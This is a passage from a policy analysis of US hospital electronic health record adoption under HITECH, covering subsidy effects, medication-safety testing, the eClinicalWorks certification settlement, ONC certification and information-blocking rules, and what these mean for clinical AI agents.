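One reason is that the studies define adoption differently. Dranove and his co-authors counted a hospital as an adopter once it had signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, electronic ordering by doctors or electronic physician notes. Adler-Milstein and Jha's starting figure of 15 percent matches a much stricter standard, the "basic" record, which requires ten functions. *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020) reports that only 28 percent of US hospitals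 had met that standard by 2011.

Everson and his co-authors show how much the adoption rate depends on what counts as adoption. Policymakers often said that 9 percent of hospitals had adopted electronic records in 2008, but that figure counted only hospitals with all ten functions. The median hospital already had six of them, and 73 percent of hospitals had at least partly installed some kind of electronic record. The difference in definitions also explains why Miller and Tucker could count 41 percent of hospitals as adopters in 2005.

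Another 28 percent of hospitals had eight or nine of the ten functions in 2008. They counted as non-adopters until they added the last one or two, which were often electronic medication orders and physician notes. Stage 1 required electronic medication orders, so the programme turned many hospitals into adopters at once. The payments may have done more to make hospitals finish their systems than to make them start. But the definition can't fully explain the results, because Dranove and colleagues found similar ones when they required both advanced functions.

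The choice of comparison group probably matters more, because psychiatric hospitals are a poor guide to what general hospitals would have done without the subsidy. Early in the programme, 12 percent of short-term acute-care hospitals had at least a basic electronic record, against 4 percent of rehabilitation hospitals and 2 percent of psychiatric hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review. New technologies often spread slowly at first and then faster, so the general hospitals' lead might have grown without any subsidy. In that case, the 7.9-point estimate is too high.

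*Meaningful Use of EHRs Among Hospitals Ineligible for Incentives* (Walker, Mora and colleagues, 2016) gives some reason to suspect this. It found that eligible and ineligible hospitals had "similar growth rates" between 2009 and 2013, even though the gap between them widened. Both can be true if growth is measured in proportion to the starting point. A group that goes from 10 to 50 percent and one that goes from 2 to 10 percent have both grown fivefold, but the first has gained 40 percentage points and the second 8.

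The estimate by Dranove and his co-authors is more likely to be too low. Their method measures only how much more a larger payment raised adoption than a smaller one. If the law convinced every hospital that paper records would become obsolete, or if certification made all of them more confident in the products, the resulting adoption would appear in their model as adoption that would have happened anyway. Their data also end in 2011, the first year of payments and well before the penalties began. Adler-Milstein and Jha's estimate covers the whole HITECH package through 2015, and they say they can't separate the effect of the payments from that of certification and technical support.

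The payments and the rules around them therefore probably account for between a third and a little over half of the rise in adoption. Both studies found a large effect, but also that much of the growth would have happened without the programme. Adler-Milstein and Jha suspect that the money worked because many hospitals already had electronic records in their long-term plans and made them a higher priority.

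There is less evidence that the programme sped up adoption by doctors. Adler-Milstein and Jha note that earlier studies of outpatient care had not found an effect. Everson and colleagues report that about 60 percent of eligible office-based providers took part, compared with 98 percent of hospitals. The programme offered far more money to each hospital than to each provider, but doctors' offices also differ from hospitals in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that larger payments would have worked.

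### The price of a faster start

The programme paid every hospital that qualified, including those that already had electronic records. Dranove and colleagues calculate that the average adopting hospital in their sample would receive $6.2 million. For every 77 hospitals that had adopted by 2011, only 10 had done so because of the money, so each additional adoption cost

$6.2 million × 77 ÷ 10 = about $48 million

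A typical system cost at least $10 million to install and run, so the government could have saved money by buying systems for the hospitals that needed persuading, if it had known which ones they were. Dranove and his co-authors doubt that Congress could have excluded early adopters, who would have felt punished for moving first.

The larger estimate implies a much lower cost per additional adopter. Hospitals received $20.9 billion through 2015. If the programme raised adoption by 40 percentage points among 4,268 hospitals, it produced about 1,700 additional adopters at roughly $12 million each.

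The value of that spending depends on how hospitals used the extra years. Dranove and his co-authors are sceptical, because many hospitals were still working out how to use the systems well. In Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, Adler-Milstein said the money might not feel well spent in 2017 but would after another decade of improvements. Neither study measured whether patients were safer.

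There was also an economic argument for some subsidy. A hospital pays for its own record system, but insurers get much of the saving from fewer duplicate tests and errors, so hospitals will buy fewer systems than would be best for everyone. Adler-Milstein found the strongest effect among for-profit hospitals, which fits this explanation.

### How the rules steered and slowed

The money also influenced what hospitals bought. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* notes that hospitals adopted the functions that meaningful use required before more advanced ones. Certification gave vendors the same priorities. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that some people described the result as a "check the box" programme whose requirements had little to do with how clinicians worked.

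Data sharing came after adoption. Blumenthal later recalled a saying from the time: "They had to operate before they could interoperate" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *AI, the healthcare industry's private-sector-led revolution*).

Each stage was also all-or-nothing. A hospital that met 18 of the 19 Stage 1 objectives got no more money than one that met none. Everson and colleagues argue that the government could instead have helped hospitals add the functions they lacked and given more money to those furthest behind.

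The later stages were harder to reach. According to AJMC, only 5.8 percent of hospitals could meet the core Stage 2 criteria in 2013, and 40.5 percent could in 2014. The government delayed Stage 2 from 2013 to 2014, and Stage 3, first planned for 2015, had not begun by the end of that year.

By then CMS had spent most of the money. Of the $15.2 billion in Medicare payments to hospitals, 79 percent was for Stage 1, according to CMS figures. Paying early gave hospitals a strong reason to start quickly but left the government with little to offer for the harder work except relief from penalties.

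Those penalties threatened the hospitals that were already struggling. Large, urban and academic hospitals tended to qualify early, while small and rural ones lagged. The American Hospital Association had warned in 2010 that many hospitals might be unable to meet the requirements, since the same criteria applied to all of them. Adler-Milstein and her colleagues later found that cost, resistance from doctors, electronic notes and the complexity of the criteria were holding hospitals back. HITECH gave regional centres $720 million to help smaller providers, less than 2 percent of what the government spent on incentive payments.

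### Would a subsidy work the same way for AI agents?

Paying people for what they would have done anyway would probably be a bigger problem with AI. In 2024, without a HITECH-style subsidy, 71 percent of US hospitals already used predictive AI inside their record systems and 31.5 percent used generative AI, according to figures Perez cites. Most of that software advises rather than acts. Suppose, though, that 80 of 100 hospitals would buy an agent anyway and a subsidy persuades five more. The government would pay for 85 agents to gain five, or 17 subsidies for each additional adopter.

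The government could also use payments to shape AI products, as it did with electronic records. If it paid only for agents that log every action and let a doctor stop a prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, vendors would probably build those features into all their products. The experience with HITECH suggests that the government should set such requirements in the first stage, while most of the money is still unspent, and that vendors would give less attention to anything not required.

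Other features of the records programme apply less well to agents. A hospital had to buy and install a record system, at a price of $10 million or more, before it got any benefit. An agent can run on hospitals' existing record systems, so the initial cost is likely to be a smaller obstacle. An agent that saves staff time also benefits the hospital that pays for it, which weakens the argument for subsidising the purchase. The argument for subsidising reports of an agent's mistakes is stronger, because the reporting hospital bears the cost while every other user of the product learns from them.

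Payments also can't remove a legal barrier, such as the licensing rules that Utah waived for its trial. Hospitals were legally free to adopt electronic records before 2009, but many held back because of the cost.

A government that subsidised agents would have to decide what counts as adoption. If it counted contracts, it would record a hospital that had signed one for a prescription agent as an adopter, even if a doctor still approved every renewal.

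## What fast adoption of electronic records did to patient safety

HITECH paid hospitals to enter medication orders by computer partly because software can check an order before the patient gets the drug. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to someone with a recorded allergy should see a warning. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a 2014 pooled analysis, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with computer ordering as with paper. Most of its studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements made at the same time may explain some of the difference.

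These benefits depend on the warnings working. Hospitals that installed ordering systems after 2009 had no comprehensive way to test them, Leah Binder says in *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* (Becker's Hospital Review). She heads the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers, which runs the main national test of these systems.

### Testing the software with dangerous prescriptions

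To take the test, a hospital enters fictitious patients into its live record system, and a clinician orders drugs for them. Many of the orders are dangerous, and experts based almost all of these on real incidents that injured or killed patients. The score is the share of dangerous orders that trigger the right warning or a block. The test also includes harmless orders, so a hospital can't pass by warning about everything.

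*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results of 2,314 hospitals over ten years.

| Type of check | Average score, 2009 | Average score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as doses too high for the patient's kidneys | 29.6% | 46.1% |
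| Allergies (highest-scoring check) | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsafe with the patient's diagnosis (among the lowest) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

In 2018, after the government had spent most of the HITECH money, the average hospital's software still missed about a third of the dangerous orders in the test. The hospitals had volunteered, and Classen and his co-authors think hospitals nationally probably did worse. The number of hospitals taking the test also grew from 157 to 1,812, so the average mixes improvement at experienced hospitals with the results of newcomers.

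The test measures warnings, not injuries, but the two seem to be related. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each 5 percent increase in a hospital's score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions.

Scores have improved since. The share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard rose from 66 percent in 2018 to 90 percent in 2025, according to the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026), though the years aren't strictly comparable because Leapfrog changed the test's content and scoring in 2020. To meet the current standard, a hospital must enter at least 85 percent of medication orders by computer, and its software must catch at least 60 percent of common, serious errors, according to the group's *Factsheet* (2026), so a hospital can qualify even if its software misses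 up to 40 percent of them.

### The same software in different hospitals

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Medi-Span, a drug database that supplies the warnings in many record systems. With every alert switched on, it scored 94 percent. Hospitals using the same product in 2018 averaged 65.7 percent, with individual scores ranging from 24 to 100 percent. On drugs that are risky for older patients, the product scored 100 percent, while the hospitals averaged 22 percent.

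Two of the paper's authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in blaming its customers' settings. But Classen and his colleagues found much the same with record systems. Vendor choice explained only about 10 percent of the variation in scores, and each of the leading vendors had at least one customer with a perfect score. In the 2024 round, the 16 hospitals in one chain all used the same record system and drug database, yet their scores ranged from 26 to 89 percent.

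Hospitals have a good reason to switch off some warnings. Doctors who see dozens of irrelevant alerts a day start dismissing all of them, including the important ones. The 94 percent score is therefore unrealistic as a target, since nobody could work with every alert on. But a hospital that switches off too many can lose a whole category of protection, and some hospitals scored zero on particular checks.

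Certification could not detect this because the certifying bodies examined each vendor's product before installation and never assessed the settings that individual hospitals chose. Testing every hospital would have been impractical. Co and colleagues expect AI tools to vary even more between hospitals, since they also depend on local data and their performance can drift. An agent that renews prescriptions could have the same problem if it relies on a hospital's existing warnings. If the hospital has switched off the kidney check and no doctor reviews the order, a mistake could go unnoticed.

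### Did patients die more or less often?

*Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) is the best-known study of electronic records and patient deaths. It covers 3,249 hospitals from 2008 to 2013 and counts deaths within 30 days among patients aged 65 and over with any of 15 common conditions. It measures adoption by the number of functions in each hospital's record system, such as medication lists or electronic ordering, rather than classing each hospital as an adopter or a non-adopter.

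Three results came out of it:

- For each function a hospital already had at the start, its death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher.
- For each of those functions, the death rate then fell by 0.09 points a year as the system matured.
- For each function a hospital added during the study, the death rate fell by 0.21 points a year.

The average hospital began with 5.7 functions and added 0.6 a year, according to Healthcare Innovation (2018). Its expected improvement each year is therefore

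(5.7 × 0.09) + (0.6 × 0.21) = 0.51 + 0.13 = 0.64 deaths per 100 admissions

This is close to the published gap of 0.67 between average adopters and non-adopters. About four-fifths of the gain comes from functions the hospitals had at the start, which suggests that learning to use a system matters more than adding more functions.

The average death rate at the start was 13.46 per 100 admissions, so a drop of 0.67 is a 5 percent fall in a single year. Better records alone are unlikely to achieve that year after year. Small and non-teaching hospitals drove the result. In UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018), the researchers suggest that adopting records prompted broader efforts to improve care at these hospitals, which may account for some of the lives saved.

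Other research points to a smaller benefit. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a 2024 review of 54 studies, found that 23 reported fewer deaths, 29 reported no significant effect and two reported more. Its pooled estimate is a reduction of about 5 percent in the odds of death, in total rather than per year.

### Why harm can rise first

The study by Lin and her co-authors is weak evidence that deaths rise when a hospital goes digital, although news reports took it to mean that they rise at first and fall later. The 0.11-point figure compares hospitals that already had more functions with hospitals that had fewer. It doesn't measure how deaths changed at any hospital during the week it switched systems. Functions that hospitals added during the study were associated with fewer deaths.

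An early rise in patient harm is still plausible. For some months a hospital may run on paper and software at once, so an allergy noted in the old chart may be missing from the new one. Staff who could write an order in seconds on paper have to search through menus while a patient waits. The software also introduces new errors, such as clicking the wrong name in a list. These dangers shrink as staff learn the system and engineers fix it, while the benefits of complete records and better-tuned warnings grow.

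*Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* describes a review of 20 trials of electronic prescribing for children. Nine of the 15 trials that measured medication errors found a significant reduction, but one study found a significant increase in deaths after a hospital introduced the software.

### How eClinicalWorks passed its test

Some of the dangers came from the products themselves. eClinicalWorks, a large supplier of electronic records software to doctors' offices, paid most of a $155 million settlement in 2017 over allegations, set out in the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, that it had obtained its certificate dishonestly.

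From 2013, certified software had to send prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard list with a code for every drug, form and dose. The codes let a pharmacy's computer read a prescription exactly as the doctor's computer wrote it. Certifying bodies checked that software met the requirement by following a published script that called for prescriptions of 16 drugs. Vendors could read the script before the test.

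According to the complaint, eClinicalWorks typed the 16 codes from the test script directly into the software it submitted for testing, instead of building the ability to look up any code on the list. In April 2013 the company declared that its product met the criteria, and in July the certifying body approved it. The certifier tested the product again in May 2015 with the same script and 16 drugs, and it passed again. The company told the government that most customers got the full lookup function by August 2016, three years after certification.

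The missing codes were one of several alleged faults. The company warned customers in 2016 that its software sometimes sent pharmacies the wrong code from another list, which could lead them to dispense the wrong drug or strength. The software also sometimes displayed several patients' information at once. If a doctor customised a prescription, it could lose its drug code, and the software then didn't check for dangerous interactions. The doctor would see no warning and could reasonably assume the drug combination was safe.

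Brendan Delaney, who worked on the system for New York City, found similar problems at the Rikers Island jail. *Death by a Thousand Clicks* (2019), an investigation by Fortune and Kaiser Health News, reports that discontinued drugs appeared as current and that about 30,000 prescriptions in 2010 lacked proper start and stop dates. Delaney sued on the government's behalf in 2015 and received about $30 million of the settlement.

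The company denied rigging the test, according to Fortune, and no court ruled on the allegations. By November 2016, 39,480 doctors and other providers using its software had told the government that they met the conditions for HITECH payments.

The certification rules required software to work safely in doctors' offices, but the certifiers' checks were weak. They tested a prepared copy against questions the vendor already had, and the second test repeated the first. If they had chosen 16 drugs at random on the day of the test, they would almost certainly have exposed a product that handled only the published ones. Leapfrog already varies its test by giving each hospital a slightly different set of orders.

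The settlement added some of the missing oversight for five years. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, publish a list of them, and pay for an outside body to review its software quality. These duties applied to only one vendor and came after a whistleblower had exposed it.

### Doctors' time and customers' silence

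Electronic records also take up a great deal of doctors' time. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016), Christine Sinsky and colleagues report that 57 US doctors, observed for a total of 430 hours, spent 49 percent of their working day on records and desk work and 27 percent face to face with patients. The study had no comparison group using paper records, so it can't show how much of this work the software created.

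The evidence that electronic records cause burnout is mixed, though many doctors blame them for it. The Rheumatologist's *Don't Automatically Blame Burnout on Electronic Health Records* (2022) reports that time spent in the record system appears to be only a minor cause. The time doctors lose to the software can still affect safety, because a hurried doctor is more likely to dismiss a warning unread.

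*Death by a Thousand Clicks* reports that vendors' contracts often included "gag clauses" that discouraged doctors and hospitals from speaking publicly about safety problems with the software. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine urged the government to ensure customers could share details of such problems, including screenshots. In 2016 Congress moved to end these restrictions for certified products, but by then most hospitals had already bought their systems.

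The clauses kept the evidence private, so nobody knows how many injuries they prolonged. They were especially harmful in a market where a vendor relied on its customers to find its bugs, as the complaint says eClinicalWorks did. In the worked example of the prescription agent, secrecy strengthens the case for delay because it lowers r, the chance that use exposes a defect and the agent is withdrawn.

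### Was the speed to blame?

One explanation for these problems is that hospitals adopted electronic records too fast. The payments pushed them to install complicated systems by fixed dates, and vendors had to meet new criteria on the same schedule. With more time, hospitals could have trained their staff and vendors could have finished their products.

Hospitals that moved at their own pace don't seem to have done much better, though. Those that took the Leapfrog test in 2009 had installed their ordering software before the first HITECH payments, and they averaged only 53.9 percent. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) studied 708 hospitals from 2000 to 2007 and found 0.182 percent lower 30-day mortality at those adopting records. That gain is modest and doesn't suggest that the unsubsidised adopters were safer than the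 later ones. Both comparisons are rough, because early adopters had older software and chose to go first.

The Department of Veterans Affairs is a more recent example of slow adoption. It brought its new record system to only six sites between October 2020 and March 2024, according to EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026). By November 2026 it had yet to fully carry out 11 of 18 recommendations from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, Oliverio (2026) reports that a former employee of Oracle, the system's supplier, alleges the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. Her claim is unproven, but the extra years evidently left some problems unresolved.

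The other explanation is that the government measured and rewarded the wrong things. It paid hospitals for using electronic ordering, whether or not the software caught dangerous orders. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) provides the best evidence that better measurement would have helped. In 2017, Leapfrog publicly gave its top rating to hospitals that scored at least 50 percent and a lower rating to those just below. Hospitals on either side of the line were otherwise much alike. A year later, those that had narrowly missed the top rating had improved 8.4 percentage points more than those that had narrowly achieved it.

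The effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 17 points, though 57 of 60 versions of the analysis found a significant effect. The clear improvement was in basic checks, which a hospital can often switch on within a year. Publishing scores may do less for the advanced checks, where hospitals perform worst. Publishing also works only on hospitals that can be graded. In 2026, after a federal court ruled against Leapfrog, it stopped grading 450 hospitals that had skipped its survey.

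On balance, poor measurement explains more of the safety problems than speed does. The Leapfrog test already existed in 2009, and most hospitals finish it in two or three hours. The government could have required hospitals to take it and publish the result before collecting a payment, with almost no delay to adoption. But speed made the mistake more expensive, because most of the money had gone out before the systems' weaknesses were widely known.

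Researchers could settle how much each factor mattered by using the differences in the size of HITECH payments, as Dranove and colleagues did. They could check whether hospitals that adopted sooner because of the money had more drug injuries, or lower test scores, than others whose systems were the same age. Those hospitals should do worse if speed was to blame. If the problem was measurement, the pace of adoption should matter little, and hospitals with published scores should do better at any pace.

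Veterans Affairs could run a better-controlled test. It deployed its electronic records system at 13 sites in 2026 and plans to add 26 more in 2027, all with the same product and owner. If it chose the order of the sites by lottery, gave some of them longer to prepare, and published safety scores for a random half, comparing injury rates would show how much the extra time and the public scores each contribute to safety.

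## Certification and data-sharing rules, from records to AI agents

By 2016 almost every US hospital had electronic records, but one patient's history was often split across several systems that couldn't exchange it. AI agents now face the same problem. To affect a patient's care, an agent has to read the patient's data and also write something, such as a prescription or a test order. It can't start work at a hospital until the record system lets it do both, so whoever controls that access has considerable control over how fast agents spread.

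### Reading a record and writing to it

Software usually connects to a record system through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can send to another. The standard for these interfaces in US health care is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). It divides a record into small units, such as one test result or one medication order, that a program can create, read, update or delete.

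To renew a prescription, an agent would read the patient's current order and test results and create a new order. How much of the record it needs to see is disputed in Utah's trial. Permission to write to the record is harder to get than permission to read it. Granting it is also more dangerous, because other doctors rely on the record and would see any mistake the agent enters.

Federal certification guarantees only that outside software can read patient records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, wants future requirements to "move beyond read-only interactions" (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). It also hopes developers will combine FHIR with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside data. For now, an outside company's agent can change a record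 only by using whatever write functions the record vendor offers, or by clicking and typing on the screen as a nurse would.

Even read access to health records through standard APIs took years to arrive, as ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) recounts. The office first required certified products to have APIs in 2015, without specifying a standard. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 then required vendors to publish APIs that let others use records "without special effort". In May 2020, the office turned this into a FHIR requirement for all certified products, with a deadline of May 2022. Because of the pandemic, it moved the deadline to the end of 2022, six years after the Act became law.

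It is hard to say how much the requirement sped up adoption. Companies had already agreed on a common way of using FHIR after the 2015 rule, and Apple was using it to put health records on iPhones in 2018. These early adopters wanted to share data, so the requirement probably mattered most for vendors that would have preferred to keep their systems closed.

### The ban on information blocking

An API is of little use if the company that runs it refuses requests, so the Cures Act also banned information blocking by developers of certified software, networks that exchange records, and hospitals and doctors. The ban covers any practice that prevents, discourages or otherwise inhibits the access, exchange or use of records, as ONC (2024) explained when it proposed a list of examples, beginning with delays. ONC withdrew the proposals from that round that it had not finalized in December 2025,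 according to the law firm McDermott, but the broad definition remains.

A developer or network can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A hospital loses three-quarters of the annual increase in its Medicare rates, the same penalty as for failing to make meaningful use of its records. A hospital that receives $50 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care and is due a 3 percent increase would lose about $1.1 million. The government has to show that a hospital or doctor knew the practice was unreasonable, but for a developer it only has to show that the company should have known the practice would interfere with data sharing.

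A record holder may refuse a request or attach conditions to it under ten exceptions. It may, for example, protect privacy or security, prevent harm to a patient, take its system down for maintenance, charge reasonable fees, or decline an infeasible request. Most of the argument about AI agents concerns these exceptions, because a vendor that wants to keep out a competitor's agent can usually find a security or feasibility reason to do so.

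*Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports an ONC finding that fewer companies may be blocking the flow of data, though some could be doing so often. The finding is based on reports from the exchanges themselves, which can't always tell deliberate blocking from a bad system.

The Cures Act also required ONC to support a national exchange, now called the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). It began operating in December 2023 and connects existing networks. For example, a hospital in Ohio and a clinic in Arizona can belong to different networks, which pass requests between them under a shared contract. ONC must approve decisions about which networks may take part, according to JD Supra. Each request includes a stated purpose, and members must respond when that purpose is treatment. Their computers generally respond automatically,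 so TEFCA is fast enough for an AI agent to use, but anyone willing to lie about the purpose could also exploit it.

### A label for predictive tools

Until 2024, certification of a record system had little to do with whether the AI inside it worked. ONC changed this with its HTI-1 rule, which ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* describes as the first of its kind. The rule could affect most of American medicine at once, since certified software supports care at more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of doctors' offices.

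From January 2025, a certified product that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC called "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these facts, which covered who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, the data it had learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to assess and manage the tool's risks. The rule did not require a tool to be accurate, so a developer could sell a poor one as long as it disclosed the required facts.

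The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the label requirement applied to tools supplied as part of certified software. It generally didn't apply if a hospital bought an agent from another company and connected it to its records, so the requirement would not have covered many of the products most likely to act on their own.

### What the government proposed and what it kept

In December 2025, ONC proposed the HTI-5 rule, which would have removed more than half of the certification criteria. The final version, released on 26 October 2026, was much more modest except in its AI provisions.

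| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria removed | 34 | 14 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria unchanged | 19 | 39 |
| AI labels and risk management | Removed | Removed from 28 December 2026 |
| Information-blocking rules | Autonomous AI added to definitions, exceptions narrowed | Decision deferred |
| Estimated savings | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

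ONC kept the basic privacy, security and usability requirements, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). It dropped the AI labels because clinicians rarely opened them during care and the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When it proposed the change, it had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

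The savings figure needs some unpacking. ONC expects developers to save $108.1 million a year, forever, starting in 2027. It discounts future savings at 7 percent a year, so their value today is

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 = about $1.54 billion

The final rule removes fewer than half as many criteria as the proposal, yet its estimated savings are slightly higher. Either the 20 criteria that ONC kept cost developers very little, or ONC changed how it estimated savings. If those criteria cost little, most of the savings come from changes that appear in both versions, and the change to the AI labels is one of the larger ones.

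The estimate also leaves out hospitals. ONC's proposal counted what developers would save and expected no offsetting costs. $108.1 million divided among the roughly 5,000 hospitals that received HITECH payments is about $21,600 per hospital per year. A hospital could easily spend that much on lawyers and analysts to get the same information for itself, and if the average hospital did, the rule would save nothing overall.

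### Who read the labels?

A large majority of commenters opposed removing the labels, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital teams that buy software, oversee the use of AI and investigate safety problems, rather than doctors at the bedside.

ONC is probably right about the doctors. A doctor who already dismisses dozens of alerts a day is not going to read 31 facts about the software behind one of them. But this is little evidence of whether the labels were useful, because a hospital chooses a sepsis tool once and then uses it on thousands of patients. A label that only five people read could still affect all of those patients.

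Epic's sepsis tool did much worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests. A label would have told those five people how Epic had validated the tool and what data it had learned from. A careful buyer could then have asked for a trial on the hospital's own patients before switching on the alerts. But disclosure only helps a hospital that has someone with the time to read it and the authority to refuse the tool, so less careful buyers would have installed it anyway.

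The best test would be to count the tools that hospitals rejected, or set up differently, because of something on a label. The requirement will have been in force for less than two years, which leaves little time for such a count. On the available evidence, the commenters have the better argument, because ONC judged the labels mostly by readers who had little use for them.

ONC could also have reduced the expense by having developers publish the information in a document instead of building and maintaining screens that showed it to clinicians during care. The document would have suited purchasing teams just as well.

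### Who does the checking now

The checking now falls mainly to hospitals. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. It also advises them to monitor the tools themselves and record the outputs that staff overrule, because no federal rule will require the developer to monitor a predictive tool after installation. In Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorisation, by contrast, the government checked the vendors itself.

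Large hospital systems can insist on such terms, but small rural hospitals buying a standard product may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. These are often the same hospitals that struggled to meet the meaningful-use deadlines.

Vendors could lose time too. If a vendor has 500 hospital customers and spends 20 hours a year on each one's questionnaire, it spends 10,000 hours a year answering questions that a single published label would cover.

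The other federal protections are weaker than ONC's argument implies. Many decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's device review. The discrimination rule does apply, and it requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race or age as inputs and to reduce any resulting discrimination. But hospitals can't do this without knowing the inputs, which is the kind of information the label supplied.

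Some local checking was always necessary. In the medication-safety tests, identical software scored very differently from one hospital to the next, which no vendor's label could have revealed. But a hospital could compare its own results with the label. If the developer reported that a tool caught 80 percent of sepsis cases and the hospital found that it caught only 50 percent, the hospital would know that something had gone wrong.

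### What the deferral means for agents

ASTP/ONC proposed that the definitions of "access" and "use" mention automated means, including autonomous AI systems. The proposal would have made information blocking harder to defend when an AI agent requested the data. ASTP/ONC said it wanted to emphasise that the definitions include automated means, which suggests it thought they already did.

PointClickCare, which supplies record software to nursing homes, used puzzles meant to keep out bots to block Real Time Medical Systems, a company that collected data from the records automatically. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against PointClickCare, relying partly on the information-blocking rules. So even without the new wording, a vendor takes a legal risk if it turns an agent away simply because it is software.

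The deferral matters more for the exceptions, particularly for agents that write to records. A record holder can call a request infeasible on the ground that an outside party wants to modify records. A vendor can't use this ground against a hospital that is its customer, but it can use it against a start-up that asks directly. ONC proposed to abolish this ground because vendors could misuse it to keep out software that hospitals and patients want. It also proposed to narrow or remove another ground, which lets a record holder refuse after offering at least two alternative ways of sharing the data, unless it already gives many similar companies what the requester wants.

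ONC's third proposal was to remove an exception, added by HTI-1, that lets a record holder insist on using TEFCA when the requester is also a member. TEFCA may not suit an agent that needs live access to one hospital's system. In *HTI-5*, a newsletter on health data, healthapiguy read the proposal as a sign that joining a federal network does not protect a company from scrutiny. All of these exceptions remain in force for now.

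The companies involved reacted predictably. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, had objected to the changes and welcomed the extra time to consider them. In *HTI-5 and the Future of Health Data Infrastructure*, Innovaccer, a software company that depends on access to other firms' systems, had warned against retreating under pressure from vendors.

The deferral is unlikely to slow all agents equally. A record vendor can let its own agent write to the record at any time, while a competitor has to negotiate for access or find a hospital willing to demand it on the competitor's behalf. The rules therefore favour agents built by record vendors, whether or not those are the safest. Some competitors may give up on the API and have their agents work through a staff member's login. That would be worse for safety, because the record might attribute an agent's change to a nurse.

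Agents can also get records through patients. A federal privacy rule announced in November 2026 gives providers 15 days to answer a patient's request for records, down from 30, and makes transfers to personal health apps free, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). An agent working for the patient could read those records but couldn't write to the hospital's system. However, federal health privacy law generally stops protecting a record once it reaches an app the patient chose, so easier access also leaves sensitive data under weaker rules.

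### Epic's case for keeping some barriers

In January 2026, Epic and several health care providers sued Health Gorilla, which connects other firms to the national record networks, and some of the firms it had connected. The plaintiffs alleged that these firms had obtained nearly 300,000 records by pretending to be treating patients, and had then marketed the records to lawyers looking for people to join lawsuits. Health Gorilla denied wrongdoing.

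In the complaint's account, a firm can get records without hacking. It joins a network, states that its purpose is treatment, and receives the record automatically. A clerk who opened one record every five minutes would get through about 100 in a working day and need around 12 years to read 300,000. Software can request that many far faster, so anyone with a false purpose can do much more damage with an agent than with a clerk.

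When ONC proposed narrowing the exceptions, it responded to such worries by saying that the remaining ones already let a record holder respond to specific threats to privacy and security. This is reasonable when the threat is visible, but the requests in Epic's complaint would have looked ordinary. They came through an approved network and gave a valid purpose, so a hospital could not have identified a specific threat until after it had sent the records.

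Epic also has a commercial interest in restricting access to records. In 2024 it cut off some customers of Particle Health, another company that retrieves records for others, on similar suspicions. Particle sued, claiming that Epic was using its control over records to shut out a competitor, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. Both companies could be right, since the same restrictions can keep out both impostors and competitors.

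The dispute is a good reason to check who is asking for records and why, but a much weaker reason to refuse outside software in general. A network could verify that a firm claiming to treat patients employs licensed clinicians, and could later audit a sample of its requests to see whether the patients had ever had an appointment. These checks would have to be stricter for companies than for patients, who already find it hard to prove their identity. Kristen Valdes and Lisa Bari, quoted in Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026), want that process made simpler. Verification might delay an honest developer by a few weeks at the start, whereas a vendor relying on a broad exception could keep the developer's agent out for years.

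## Federal device review of clinical AI agents

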